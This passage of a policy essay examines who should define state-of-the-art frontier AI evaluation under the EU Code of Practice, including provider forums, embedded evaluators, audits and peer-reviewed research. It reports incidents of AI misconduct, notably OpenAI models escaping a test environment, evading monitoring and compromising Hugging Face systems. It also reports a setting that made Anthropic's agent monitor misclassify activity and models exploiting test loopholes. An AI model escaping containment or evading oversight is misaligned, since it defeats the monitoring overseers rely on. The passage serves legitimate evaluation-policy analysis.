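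The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and was satisfied that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She nevertheless encouraged it to press the standards organisations for more openness and made several suggestions. The decision leaves the confidentiality rules in place, so if JTC 21 set a minimum of ten attempts, a critic could obtain the final text but might never learn which companies had opposed requiring fifty.

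### What a standard could settle

The hacking test largely supports the view that standards work for stable matters, such as statistics and reporting, but fail for elicitation. However, some elicitation rules could also last.

Suppose a provider runs the task 20 times and the model succeeds once. There are two common ways to turn this into a ten-attempt score. One treats the 5% success rate as exact and gives 40%. The other calculates how often ten runs picked at random from the 20 would include the successful one, and gives 50%. The second method is correct on average, while the first tends to give a score that is too low.

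With so few runs, neither figure is reliable. A 95% confidence interval for the one-attempt rate runs from about 0.1% to 25%, so the ten-attempt score could be anywhere from 1% to 94%. With 1,000 runs and 50 successes, both methods give about 40%, and the interval for the ten-attempt score narrows to roughly 32–49%. A standard could choose the formula, require a confidence interval and set a minimum number of runs, and these rules would still apply when the next model appeared.

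Reporting requirements are nearly as stable. A standard could require providers to state the number of attempts, the tools, the computing budget and the exact version of the model. Drafters could build on STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers have proposed, and on the American draft AI 800-2, which covers some of the same material. The list would need occasional additions, since a form designed for question-and-answer tests would miss much of what matters in a test of agents.

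Elicitation is harder to specify. Pouget and her co-authors contrast AI with food safety, where long experience with the same products lets experts set a maximum lead content. They consider similar numerical limits unlikely in the AI Act's high-risk standards because the field is too diverse and too young. For example, a minimum of ten attempts in hacking tests might be reasonable when each attempt costs €100 but far too low if the cost falls to €1.

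A standard could prescribe a procedure for choosing the number of attempts instead of fixing the number itself. For example, providers could be required to keep doubling the number of attempts until doubling again adds less than two percentage points, or until they have spent as much as the attacker in their risk scenario could. With a fixed success rate of 5% per attempt, the score would reach about 98% at 80 attempts and then level off. Such a rule could remain usable for several generations of models, and it would have exposed the weakness of the one-attempt test.

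But the procedure works only if the tools are good. A model with poor tools may level off at 15% however often it tries, and the provider could stop there and still comply with the standard. Judging which tools are good enough takes recent experience with the strongest models, which is difficult to write into a standard. Under the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and others should be able to reproduce the tests. A requirement to "use the best available tools" would probably fail that review. A standard that named specific tools could pass, but those tools might be out of date by the time the standard's reference was published in the Official Journal.

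JTC 21 could try to solve this by referring to an outside list of current tools that someone else would keep up to date. The Commission's request makes that difficult as well, because it requires such references to be clear and specific. The requirement is sensible, because if the list could change after the Commission had approved the standard, whoever maintained it could alter part of EU law without further review.

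## Industry groups: model providers and external evaluators

Anyone who keeps a list of the best testing tools has to use them on the newest models. The people who do this every week work for model providers or for the few outside organisations that providers invite in. Providers and outside evaluators have each formed a group that publishes advice on evaluation, but neither group can make a company follow it. Both also have a stake in what counts as the state of the art, because providers have to pass the tests and evaluators gain work and influence when the rules require more testing.

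### What the providers write together

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum is a non-profit whose members fund it and sit on its board. Mistral AI and xAI, which have signed the Code, are not among those six companies, and neither is any Chinese provider. The Forum's *Publications* page lists 24 briefs, reports and research updates from October 2023 to July 2026, about one every six weeks. The Forum also comments on NIST's drafts, so its views can reach government guidance.

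The Frontier Model Forum began its work on evaluation with interviews and workshops for safety staff at its member companies. This is an efficient way to record what the companies do, though it is unlikely to reveal a weakness they all share, because no participant would think to mention it. On some subjects the group has also consulted outside experts, as it did for its overview of biological tests.

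The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from July 2024, is now mainly of historical interest. It notes that researchers had little scientific consensus to draw on. It recommends varying the wording of prompts, testing for both ordinary and hostile use, and publishing only part of a test so that future models cannot learn all the answers. Its most debatable advice is to consider "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people can already do with, say, a search engine. This makes sense for a single product, but once several models can help a hacker, each new one adds little further danger, and every provider could defend its release by pointing to its competitors.

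The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) goes into more detail and describes three common types of assessment:

- A relative assessment compares a new model with an earlier one that the company already considers safe.
- A bottleneck assessment checks for a particular skill that experts think most attackers lack.
- In a threat simulation, people act out much of an attack with and without the model, to show how much it helps.

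Relative assessments take little effort, but they can miss changes that build up over several releases. If a company skips deeper testing whenever a model scores no more than three points above its predecessor, the score could rise by 15 points over five releases without anyone running a threat simulation. The report mentions, as a remedy, setting in advance an increase or a date that triggers fuller testing.

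The report's guidance on elicitation largely supports the critic in the hacking dispute. It says the amount of effort should depend on what the relevant attackers could realistically achieve with their resources. It also recommends testing a version of the model that seldom refuses, and leaving a margin for better techniques that appear after release. But it doesn't specify a number of attempts, and it says any method that rigorously links evidence to conclusions about safety "may be equally valid". The provider could cite that line to defend its single attempt.

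The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) covers checks by outsiders, who can repeat the company's test, review its design or apply their own methods. The company's choice among these affects what the assessment can find. An assessor who repeats the one-attempt test will confirm the 5% figure. One who reviews the design could ask whether a single attempt resembles a real attack, and one who applies their own methods could allow ten attempts. In February 2026 the Forum published a report on managing advanced cyber risks, the field the hacking test belongs to.

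The 2024 brief only makes recommendations. The reports on capability assessments and third-party assessments describe what members do or are considering, and the third-party report explicitly states that these practices are not prescribed standards. Each member's promises are in its own safety framework, which it writes and can change.

### First to see the failures

The case for listening to providers is that they know things about testing that outsiders cannot. They work with a model for months before release, and the engineers who trained it know which tools and prompts suit it. Providers also see failures first. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test environment, evaded monitoring and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Providers that share such experience could improve their tests long before a standards committee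 met to discuss the problem. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have had an information-sharing agreement since March 2025.

A model provider can miss a failure even when it is the first in a position to notice it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) points out that incidents in Anthropic's own cyber tests initially went undetected.

The argument against industry groups is that providers would choose the tests they have to pass. For example, if a hacking task counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, extra attempts can raise a model's score but never lower it, so a provider that wants a low score will prefer fewer attempts. Providers also compete on release dates, and a document that all of them must accept will tend to suit the provider that wants to test least.

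Under the Code, agreement among providers defines best practice, and the state of the art is a higher standard. Even a unanimous text would therefore establish only best practice. It could still be useful as a minimum. If the six companies wrote that they always allow at least ten attempts, a provider that allowed only one could hardly claim to be at the forefront.

### Twelve attempts or fifty

The public record partly shows whether providers agree at all. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared what eight companies had reported about elicitation with what Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires.

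| Company and model | Repeated attempts it reported |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5, in a virology test |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 12, in hacking challenges and on simulated networks |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10–50 in hacking tests; 50 in tests for deceptive behaviour |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | Nothing about elicitation |

On the invented task, where each attempt has a 5% chance of success, OpenAI's 12 attempts would give a score of 46%, and Google DeepMind's range of attempts would give scores from 40% to 92%. A regulator could not compare the two companies' results without knowing much more about the runs that produced them.

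In 2025 providers had no common number of attempts to allow a model, and "best practice" in the Code's sense hardly existed on this question. But the two companies that gave a number for hacking tests both allowed far more than one attempt. Under either company's practice, the model in the example would exceed the 20% threshold at which its provider had promised stronger safeguards. The disagreement among providers therefore does little to justify allowing only one attempt.

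The five blanks are harder to interpret, because a company that reported nothing may still have tested thoroughly. Meta had belonged to the Frontier Model Forum for almost a year when it released Llama 4, so the Forum's members did not have even a common way of reporting.

Since then, companies have also published their own advice. OpenAI wants evaluation reports to state which claim a test was meant to support and to describe the "harness", the software and tools around the model. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) concedes that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means only that it scored better on tests that someone built. Both points are sensible and would help a critic show what is wrong with the one-attempt test. But each company wrote its advice alone, and other providers have no duty to follow it.

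### Evaluators state their conditions

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. Until then, evaluators had mostly tested models from outside, shortly before release. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out five conditions for making such work credible:

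1. Companies must not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and payment must not depend on the findings.
2. Companies should admit several evaluators with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. Companies may remove only narrow categories of sensitive information, within a time limit.
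4. Companies must not retaliate against an evaluator for unflattering conclusions, and its funding should survive them.
5. Evaluators should get the same access as senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments.

The AI Evaluator Forum is an association of twelve research organisations. More than 100 people signed its letter in a personal capacity, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several organisations that could win the work. A few evaluators have begun to use AEF-1, the group's more detailed standard for its members' contracts and conduct.

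These conditions cover the relationship between a company and its evaluator and leave the choice of test to them. They would not settle how many attempts a hacking test needs, but an evaluator that thought one attempt was too few could say so publicly without losing its funding.

Apollo Research, which specialises in AI models that deceive their developers, proposed a way to choose the tests in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Evaluators would take the safety claims a developer chooses to make, decide how to test them, and try to verify or falsify them. For the hacking task, the developer might claim that its model cannot break into the server, and an evaluator could refute this with ten attempts.

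A company could protect itself by claiming very little. If a model succeeds on 5% of first attempts, for example, no evaluator could refute the claim that it "rarely succeeds at the first attempt". Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) avoids this problem for scheming by listing four claims that every developer must be able to make with confidence: that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that the model never tried to do so while the company used it internally, and that monitors would detect such reasoning. A comparable list for cyber risks would have to specify how persistent an attacker each claim covers.

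### What evaluators found inside

Two early visits give some evidence that access of this kind reveals more. In March 2026 one employee of METR, an organisation that tests what models can do on their own, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The visit exposed several previously unknown weaknesses. In one case, changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, which made monitoring much less likely to cover it. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR considered this flaw very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

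METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not question the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) describes this problem.

In a paper for GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators continuous access instead of short visits. A detailed public report would come out at least every quarter, twice as often as the Code's cycle for updating model reports. Evaluators would keep control of the text, and serious concerns would go to the company's board. The paper also mentions the option of a contract that lets the company withdraw before the findings come out. This would undermine the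 arrangement, because if companies left whenever a draft looked bad, the public would see mostly good reports.

Practice so far is more modest than the proposals. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of these agreements, under which six people will work at OpenAI for four months within an agreed scope of access and may publicly explain the limits of that access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo's own description of the access as "scoped" supports that reading.

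Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. If that is right, the state of the art is now to evaluate the company developing the model rather than just the finished model, and a provider that allows ten attempts on the release version may still be behind.

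### Audits need something to audit against

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes broader outside scrutiny, in which auditors would use confidential information to verify a company's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper describes four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best of current practice, in which outsiders rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second level, the near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential material and assess the company as a whole. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

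The auditors would compare a company with its own policies, the applicable law and the industry's best practices. That works well for checking facts, such as whether the provider really ran the hacking task a thousand times and counted 50 successes. But neither the law nor the industry supplies a criterion for deciding whether one attempt was enough. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors define their own criteria. If each auditor does so, however, a provider could look for an auditor who is satisfied with one attempt.

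The paper recommends standard terms of engagement to prevent such shopping. It also recommends an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body like the one that oversees the accountants of listed companies in the United States. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on the body's standards, so private evaluators would not ultimately decide what counts as good evaluation.

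### The next invitation

An external evaluator needs the provider's permission to do its job. Apollo Research (2026) notes that companies grant access before release voluntarily. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that external evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their tests less rigorous. A company that dislikes an evaluator's report can choose a different evaluator next time.

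In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 does not solve this problem. He finds that it overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also argues that it cannot stop an evaluator's hope of future access from influencing its current report. His earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), traces how staff and money move between evaluators, AI companies and charities linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much work on AI risk.

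The point about future access is the strongest because it applies to every evaluator, even honest and well-funded ones. The ties to charities are harder to judge. Donors who fear a catastrophe may welcome alarming results, while an evaluator who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to be lenient. These biases may not cancel out, and readers of a report cannot tell which was stronger. Bak-Coleman also has a position, since he dismisses as cranks those who claim that AI is about to destroy humanity.

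Evaluators also benefit from rules that require their services. The Code already calls for independent external evaluators, and Illinois will require large developers to commission a yearly audit. Apollo published its case for embedded evaluators while preparing to become one, and its pilot at OpenAI followed seven weeks later. Staff at the evaluators Apollo, METR and Transluce helped write the auditing paper. Markus Anderljung co-wrote both that paper and GovAI's, signed the evaluators' letter and sits on the Scientific Panel. Because of these overlaps, agreement among the documents is weaker evidence than agreement among independent ones would be.

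The proposals may still be right, and METR's findings at Anthropic support them. If METR reports that a setting disables monitoring, Anthropic can check by trying it. But an evaluator's argument that every provider needs a permanent team of outsiders is harder to test directly, and the evaluator stands to gain if providers accept it.

Several safeguards could reduce these conflicts:

- **Disclosure** is cheap, but it cannot reveal an unspoken hope of being invited back.
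- **Recusal** works only for individuals. Apollo Research excludes staff with a financial interest in the company under evaluation, but this leaves the organisation's own interest in further work.
- **Cooling-off periods** would address the job offers that worry Bak-Coleman. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before they take paid work from a bank they supervised. In a field with so few experts, a long wait could also put people off becoming evaluators.
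- **Public or pooled funding** would stop a company from paying its own tester. For example, providers could pay into a fund from which a public body commissions the work.
- **Rotation** would weaken the threat of not being invited back, because the evaluator would have to leave anyway. But the flaw METR found took detailed knowledge of one company's systems, which a newcomer would have to acquire again.

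Pooled funding and rotation would work better together than separately. A public body could assign two evaluators to each company with overlapping terms, so that one always knows the company's systems. The company could still refuse them access unless they had a legal right to it, which private evaluators have only if a regulator such as the AI Office appoints them.

### Quick answers without a mandate

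Model providers and external evaluators both have the expertise to judge which methods work. A provider knows its own models in depth and has the computing power to run a hacking task thousands of times. An evaluator that works with several companies can compare their methods and notice, for example, that one allows 12 attempts where another allows 50. Each is stronger on some risks than on others, and Charnock and colleagues expect that broad assessments will need several evaluation organisations.

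Providers cannot qualify as independent judges of their own tests. External evaluators can be independent of a company in the Code's sense and still depend on its goodwill for access. The AI Office's planned scoring system should help detect financial ties, but it would not give evaluators a right of access.

Model providers and external evaluators act far faster than any public body. Altman made OpenAI's promise on 12 September 2026. The evaluators' letter followed six days after the promise, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* followed after nine days, and OpenAI signed its four agreements after 65 days. Ten weeks after the letter, the AI Office offered proposals by Apollo and the AI Evaluator Forum as models in its call for participants. Whoever writes first has a good chance of supplying the draft that everyone else amends, which gives them a form of authority without a legal mandate.

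**Legitimacy** is the weakest point for both. No law gives either group the task, and a company or citizen who disagrees with their advice has nowhere to appeal. The evaluators' letter has wider support, with signatories from academia, civil society and the industry, but signing it does not make them representatives of the people at risk. The Frontier Model Forum invites comments on its reports, but its member companies remain free to ignore them.

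Openness would be the easiest thing for providers and evaluators to improve. They have records of many thousands of test runs, which anyone with the right skills could use to work out how the success rate rises with repeated attempts. They could publish the counts of successes and failures without revealing how to carry out an attack. Until they do, other researchers cannot check whether ten attempts are enough, and regulators have to rely on people with a stake in the answer.

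## Peer-reviewed research and scientific consensus reports

Researchers at universities and non-profits invent many of the tests that providers use and find many of the faults in those tests. Unlike the industry groups' advice, their papers usually go through peer review. Before accepting a paper, a journal or conference asks a few experts in the field, mostly anonymous and unpaid, to look for weaknesses.

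If the provider in the hacking dispute submitted its one-attempt test as a paper, reviewers would ask whether the conclusion follows from the 5% score, whether the work is new, and whether another team could repeat it from the description. A good reviewer would also ask what happens with more attempts. But reviewers rarely rerun a test, because that takes access to the model, money for computing and far more time than they have, so acceptance means that a few experts found the paper convincing as written.

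The Code, published as the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, counts peer-reviewed publications and test methods among the signs that an evaluation team is qualified. Its glossary also lists successful peer review as a way to show that a result is reproducible. This second use is lenient, since a reviewer who has not rerun the test can only judge whether it looks repeatable. Reproduction by independent third parties, which the glossary also lists, is much better evidence.

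Under the Code, providers must also gather existing research on each risk, for instance through literature reviews, and use it to design their evaluations. A provider could therefore hardly claim to be unaware of a well-known paper on repeated attempts.

### What reviewers let through

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined benchmarks that had passed peer review. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189 that seemed to be about benchmarks for language models, an AI model helped cut these to 522, and 29 experts then chose 445 for full review. The experts recorded how each paper defined what it measured, chose its tasks, scored the answers and supported its claims.

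Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the ability or quality their benchmarks were meant to measure. But 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Reporting scores without confidence intervals can give a false appearance of progress. If one model solves 40 of 200 hacking tasks and another solves 50, the second scores five percentage points higher. If the results are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −3 to +13 points, so the second model could actually be slightly weaker.

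Words like "harmlessness" have no agreed meaning, so reviewers are not always at fault for accepting a contested definition, and a paper that states which meaning it uses can still be useful. Missing statistics are harder to excuse because they take little work to include. Bean recalls in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* that one reviewer of the study described its advice as "well-known practices for writing a valid scientific paper", applied to AI. If so, the conferences did not enforce standards they already knew.

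The review's experts agreed only moderately when two of them coded the same paper (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Few of the benchmarks they reviewed dealt with safety, and most came out before AI agents were common. Two later studies fill some of that gap. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and also found serious shortcomings. It recommends, among other things, better measures of probability. For the hacking task, this might be the chance that an attacker with a given budget gets in, which is more useful than an average score.

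The second study, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), used an AI agent to read the instructions, files and scoring rules of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Some benchmarks came from recent model releases, and others from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. In 25.7% of the tasks, the agent flagged a major fault, such as a wrong answer key or a missing tool that the instructions told the model to use. The figure was 42.2% in safety and alignment benchmarks, where about half of the faults concerned scoring.

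Human experts checked 56 of the major faults and fully confirmed 73% of them. If that rate held for every flagged task, roughly a fifth of all tasks would still have a major fault. The true share could be higher, because the agent also missed a third of the faults that the maintainers of one benchmark had found.

When Wang and colleagues removed the flagged tasks, average scores on two well-known benchmarks for agents rose by almost 10%. The faulty tasks had made the models look less capable than they were. In a test for dangerous abilities, the same kind of error would make models look safer than they are.

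### A reporting standard from researchers

Researchers have also tried to fix the reports that companies publish about their own tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up a checklist for benchmark tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Among other things, a report should:

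- explain which threat the test relates to, and which results would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent;
- give an example question, the number of questions and the method of scoring;
- identify the exact model version, the safeguards that were active and the elicitation techniques;
- state how many times the evaluators ran the test and how uncertain the result is;
- compare the model with human experts, or explain why that would not make sense;
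- say what evidence would prove the conclusion wrong.

STREAM covers the quality of the report, not of the test itself. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to hacking. If someone did so, a provider could comply fully with a single attempt, as long as it disclosed this. The disclosure would at least let critics see how the test was done.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models are from spring 2025 and long out of date. The companies wrote the reports before STREAM existed, so the comparison shows what they chose to disclose without a standard.

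Together, the reports at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, but no single report came close to that number. OpenAI's met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test and 8 of 22 for another, while Google DeepMind's never met more than 5 of 19. None of the companies gave an example question, a full account of elicitation or specific conditions that would overturn its conclusions.

A small change in test method can hide progress from one model to the next. OpenAI tested o3 and its predecessor o1 on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to find problems in laboratory procedures, a skill that matters for biological weapons. OpenAI reported that both models scored 59% on a version with one correct option per question. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later used its recommended version, in which a model must pick out every correct option, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored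 35%.

McCaslin and Righetti helped write both STREAM and the comparison, so they were scoring companies against their own rules. As a precaution, two people scored most of the tests separately, and the companies' safety teams could object before publication. The Future of Life Institute compared elicitation and found large gaps in reports on newer models too.

No company has to use STREAM. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes pressuring researchers through the conference. It argues that safety claims become harder to reproduce as their consequences grow, when they should become easier. Researchers would probably comply because they need conference papers for their careers. But companies publish their model reports on their own websites, where no reviewer can reject them.

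### Tests that wear out

FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, shows how quickly a test can stop being useful. The best model scored about 5% on its hardest section, Tier 4, when Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, launched that section in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

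That took 14 months. A conference paper often takes about half a year from submission to publication, and a journal article can take longer. A team that read a paper about Tier 4, ran a follow-up study and submitted it for review could easily have published after the test had stopped distinguishing between the best models. FrontierMath measures mathematical skill, not danger, but if every new model passes a hacking test, evaluators likewise can no longer use it to rule out dangerous ability.

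Benchmarks also fail because of their own flaws. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can repair real software. OpenAI published it in 2024 as a checked version of an older benchmark, but said in February 2026 that it had lost its value. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests OpenAI examined rejected correct solutions.

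Researchers had warned of related problems earlier. Wang and colleagues cite 2024 work by Aleithan and colleagues, who found leaked solutions in the original SWE-bench, and a 2025 paper by Boxi Yu and colleagues, who found that 5.2% of the tasks in the Verified version had inadequate tests. These findings were a reason to be careful with the scores, but none of these researchers could retire the benchmark, and OpenAI could retire it only for its own use.

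Published research also tends to test models that trail the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, analysed 18,574 papers and preprints that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. They compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. On an index that gives GPT-5 a score of 150, the median paper was 10.45 points behind, a larger gap than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The lag was growing by about four points a year.

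The size of the lag is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with full texts gave their test dates, and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the rest. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a ranked model, the median lag was 3.52 points. Slow publication may not be the main cause, since researchers may choose older models because they are cheaper. Whatever the cause, if a regulator reads a 2026 paper showing that giving a model ten attempts adds little to its hacking score, the model tested may be one that could barely hack.

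### Faster than peer review

AI researchers rarely wait for peer review before posting their work as preprints, which anyone can read and criticise the same day. Gringras and Salahshoor posted their first version on 5 May 2026 and were revising it by September. Wang and colleagues released their findings for every task, so a benchmark's creators can check whether a reported fault is real. But a careless preprint looks much like a careful one, and a regulator without its own specialists could easily rely on the careless one.

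Independent reproduction is stronger evidence for a result than either a preprint or peer review. If two teams using different software both find that ten attempts raise the success rate from 5% to about 40%, a provider will have trouble dismissing the result, because both teams are unlikely to have made the same error.

Outsiders often cannot repeat tests of frontier models because companies keep the unprotected versions of their models and much of the surrounding software to themselves. McCaslin and colleagues warn that even a very detailed report may not be enough to repeat a test. Researchers can measure how results change with repeated attempts on downloadable models, but the resulting curve may not apply to a stronger model that learns more from each failure.

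The European Commission's text of the Code offers a partial remedy. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to their most capable model versions, including those with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one. They must not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days. University researchers could use this access to check a provider's hacking score. But the provider selects the evaluators under criteria it publishes, and the checks happen only after its model is on the market.

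A paper that described a biological weapons test in full could help someone build a weapon, and future models could learn the answers. STREAM's solution is to leave such details out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a safety institute, and include a statement from that body. This is sensible, but everyone else then has to trust that body's reading of the evidence.

### Why the international report doesn't rank methods

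Individual papers often conflict, so a regulator may prefer an account of what the literature as a whole supports. The most prominent such account is the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February. Governments started the series at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in the UK. More than 30 people write the report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has ultimate responsibility for it.

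Specialists first comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel whose members were nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The writers have full discretion over the content, so reviewers can't veto anything. This is an advantage over a standards committee, where a dispute can lead members to delete the passage.

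The writers use their freedom to describe evidence, and they make no policy recommendations. For example, they report that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. The AI Office could cite that finding when it asks a provider how it checked for such behaviour, but the finding does not establish which check is good enough. Even the safety institutes' network, whose guidance is cautious, goes further by recommending particular practices.

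Ranking evaluation methods has legal as well as scientific implications, because under EU law a statement that one-attempt hacking tests are behind the state of the art would suggest that certain companies are breaking the rules. Governments with very different views on regulation support the report partly because it avoids such conclusions. If it began to make them, some governments would probably withdraw, and the report would lose the broad support that makes it worth citing.

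That breadth is unusual. The nominating countries include China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Rwanda, but not the United States, home to most of the leading developers. The report's expertise overlaps with that of other bodies, since Bengio also helped lead the drafting of the Code and sits on the Scientific Panel. The first two editions came out 13 months apart, which is too slow to track individual methods.

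### Regulators and researchers write together

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026), published in *Science* the same month, links research and law more closely. It is about how much testing a regulator can fairly demand, and it grew out of the AI Office's April 2025 workshop. Nine of its 22 authors worked at the AI Office and two at the Commission's research service. Most of the others came from universities, think tanks and evaluation organisations.

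EU law requires public measures to be proportionate, and the paper turns the three parts of that principle into questions about tests:

1. Is the test **suitable**? It has to give enough information about the risk, which means it should be realistic, able to detect changes in ability, tied to a specific danger and scientifically sound.
2. Is it **necessary**? It is not if another test would be at least as informative and less of a burden.
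3. Is it **balanced**? The burden must not clearly outweigh what the regulator learns, given the model's risk and the provider's size.

Mougan and colleagues apply this to three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. HonestCyberEval is cheap and shows the model the code that contains the planted flaws. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but passing is only weak evidence that it would succeed. BountyBench more closely matches security experts' working conditions and takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to cost the most. The regulator could start with the cheapest test and require a harder one only if the results are concerning.

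This approach favours the critic in the hacking dispute. A one-attempt test is a reasonable first screen, and a model that fails all of a thousand runs may need no further testing on that task. But 50 successes in a thousand runs are not a clear failure, so the provider should move on to a more demanding test. It can't reasonably object to the expense, because it can calculate the ten-attempt score from its existing logs. By the same principle, the AI Office would struggle to justify requiring fifty attempts if it learned hardly anything from them that it had not learned from ten.

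The paper doesn't say how to quantify the information a test provides, or how much is enough. It leaves both as research problems and acknowledges that someone will have to make a value judgement. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) says the article does not represent or commit the AI Office.

Working together teaches the Office's staff what scientists can measure, and researchers that they should record how much a test costs as well as how well it works. It also brings familiar conflicts of interest. Vasilios Mavroudis co-wrote both the paper and HonestCyberEval, one of the three tests the paper compares, and Dan Lahav declares a financial stake in Irregular, an AI security company. Providers will also be tempted to read the paper as a preview of official policy, despite its disclaimer.

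### Nobody to announce the result

Research draws on a wider range of **expertise** than any single institution. The benchmark review alone involved 42 researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and universities in several countries, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025). Experience with the newest models is what outside researchers most often lack.

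Authors vary in their **independence**. Some work for AI companies or evaluators, and others depend on donors with strong views about AI risk. Open publication helps because rival researchers without such ties can repeat the work and have a professional reason to expose mistakes. This protection is weakest for closed models and secret test questions, which few rivals can examine.

Researchers can post a finding within days, but the article in *Science* appeared ten months after the workshop that led to it. An automated audit like the one by Wang and colleagues could speed up the search for faults if people check what it flags.

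Research gets its **legitimacy** from openness, because anyone can publish a reply and a better argument can win no matter who makes it. But researchers have no mandate to set rules for companies, and the public has no say in which questions they study. A provider that loses the argument can keep its practices and cite an older paper to support them.

Conferences and journals decide which papers to publish, but they don't decide which evaluation methods are still good enough. Epoch AI could declare Tier 4 of FrontierMath saturated because it runs the test. No organization is in charge of the practice of giving a model one attempt at a hacking task, so no one would have the authority to withdraw it, even if every researcher in the field considered it obsolete.

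## Procedures that divide the work among several bodies

The EU already has a procedure for updating a legal standard as technology changes. Factories must limit their pollution in line with the "best available techniques", which change as engineers develop better filters and cleaner processes. A technical office collects the evidence on these techniques, industry and environmental groups debate it, national governments vote on the result, and the Commission makes it binding. Because the work is divided, no single body has to be expert, independent and legitimate all at once.

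### How the Seville process works

The Industrial Emissions Directive covers large polluters such as power stations, ceramics factories and intensive pig farms. It defines the "best" techniques as those most effective at protecting the environment as a whole. An "available" technique is one that an industry could adopt on viable economic and technical terms and that an operator can reasonably obtain. An excellent filter may therefore not count as "available" if only one company can make it.

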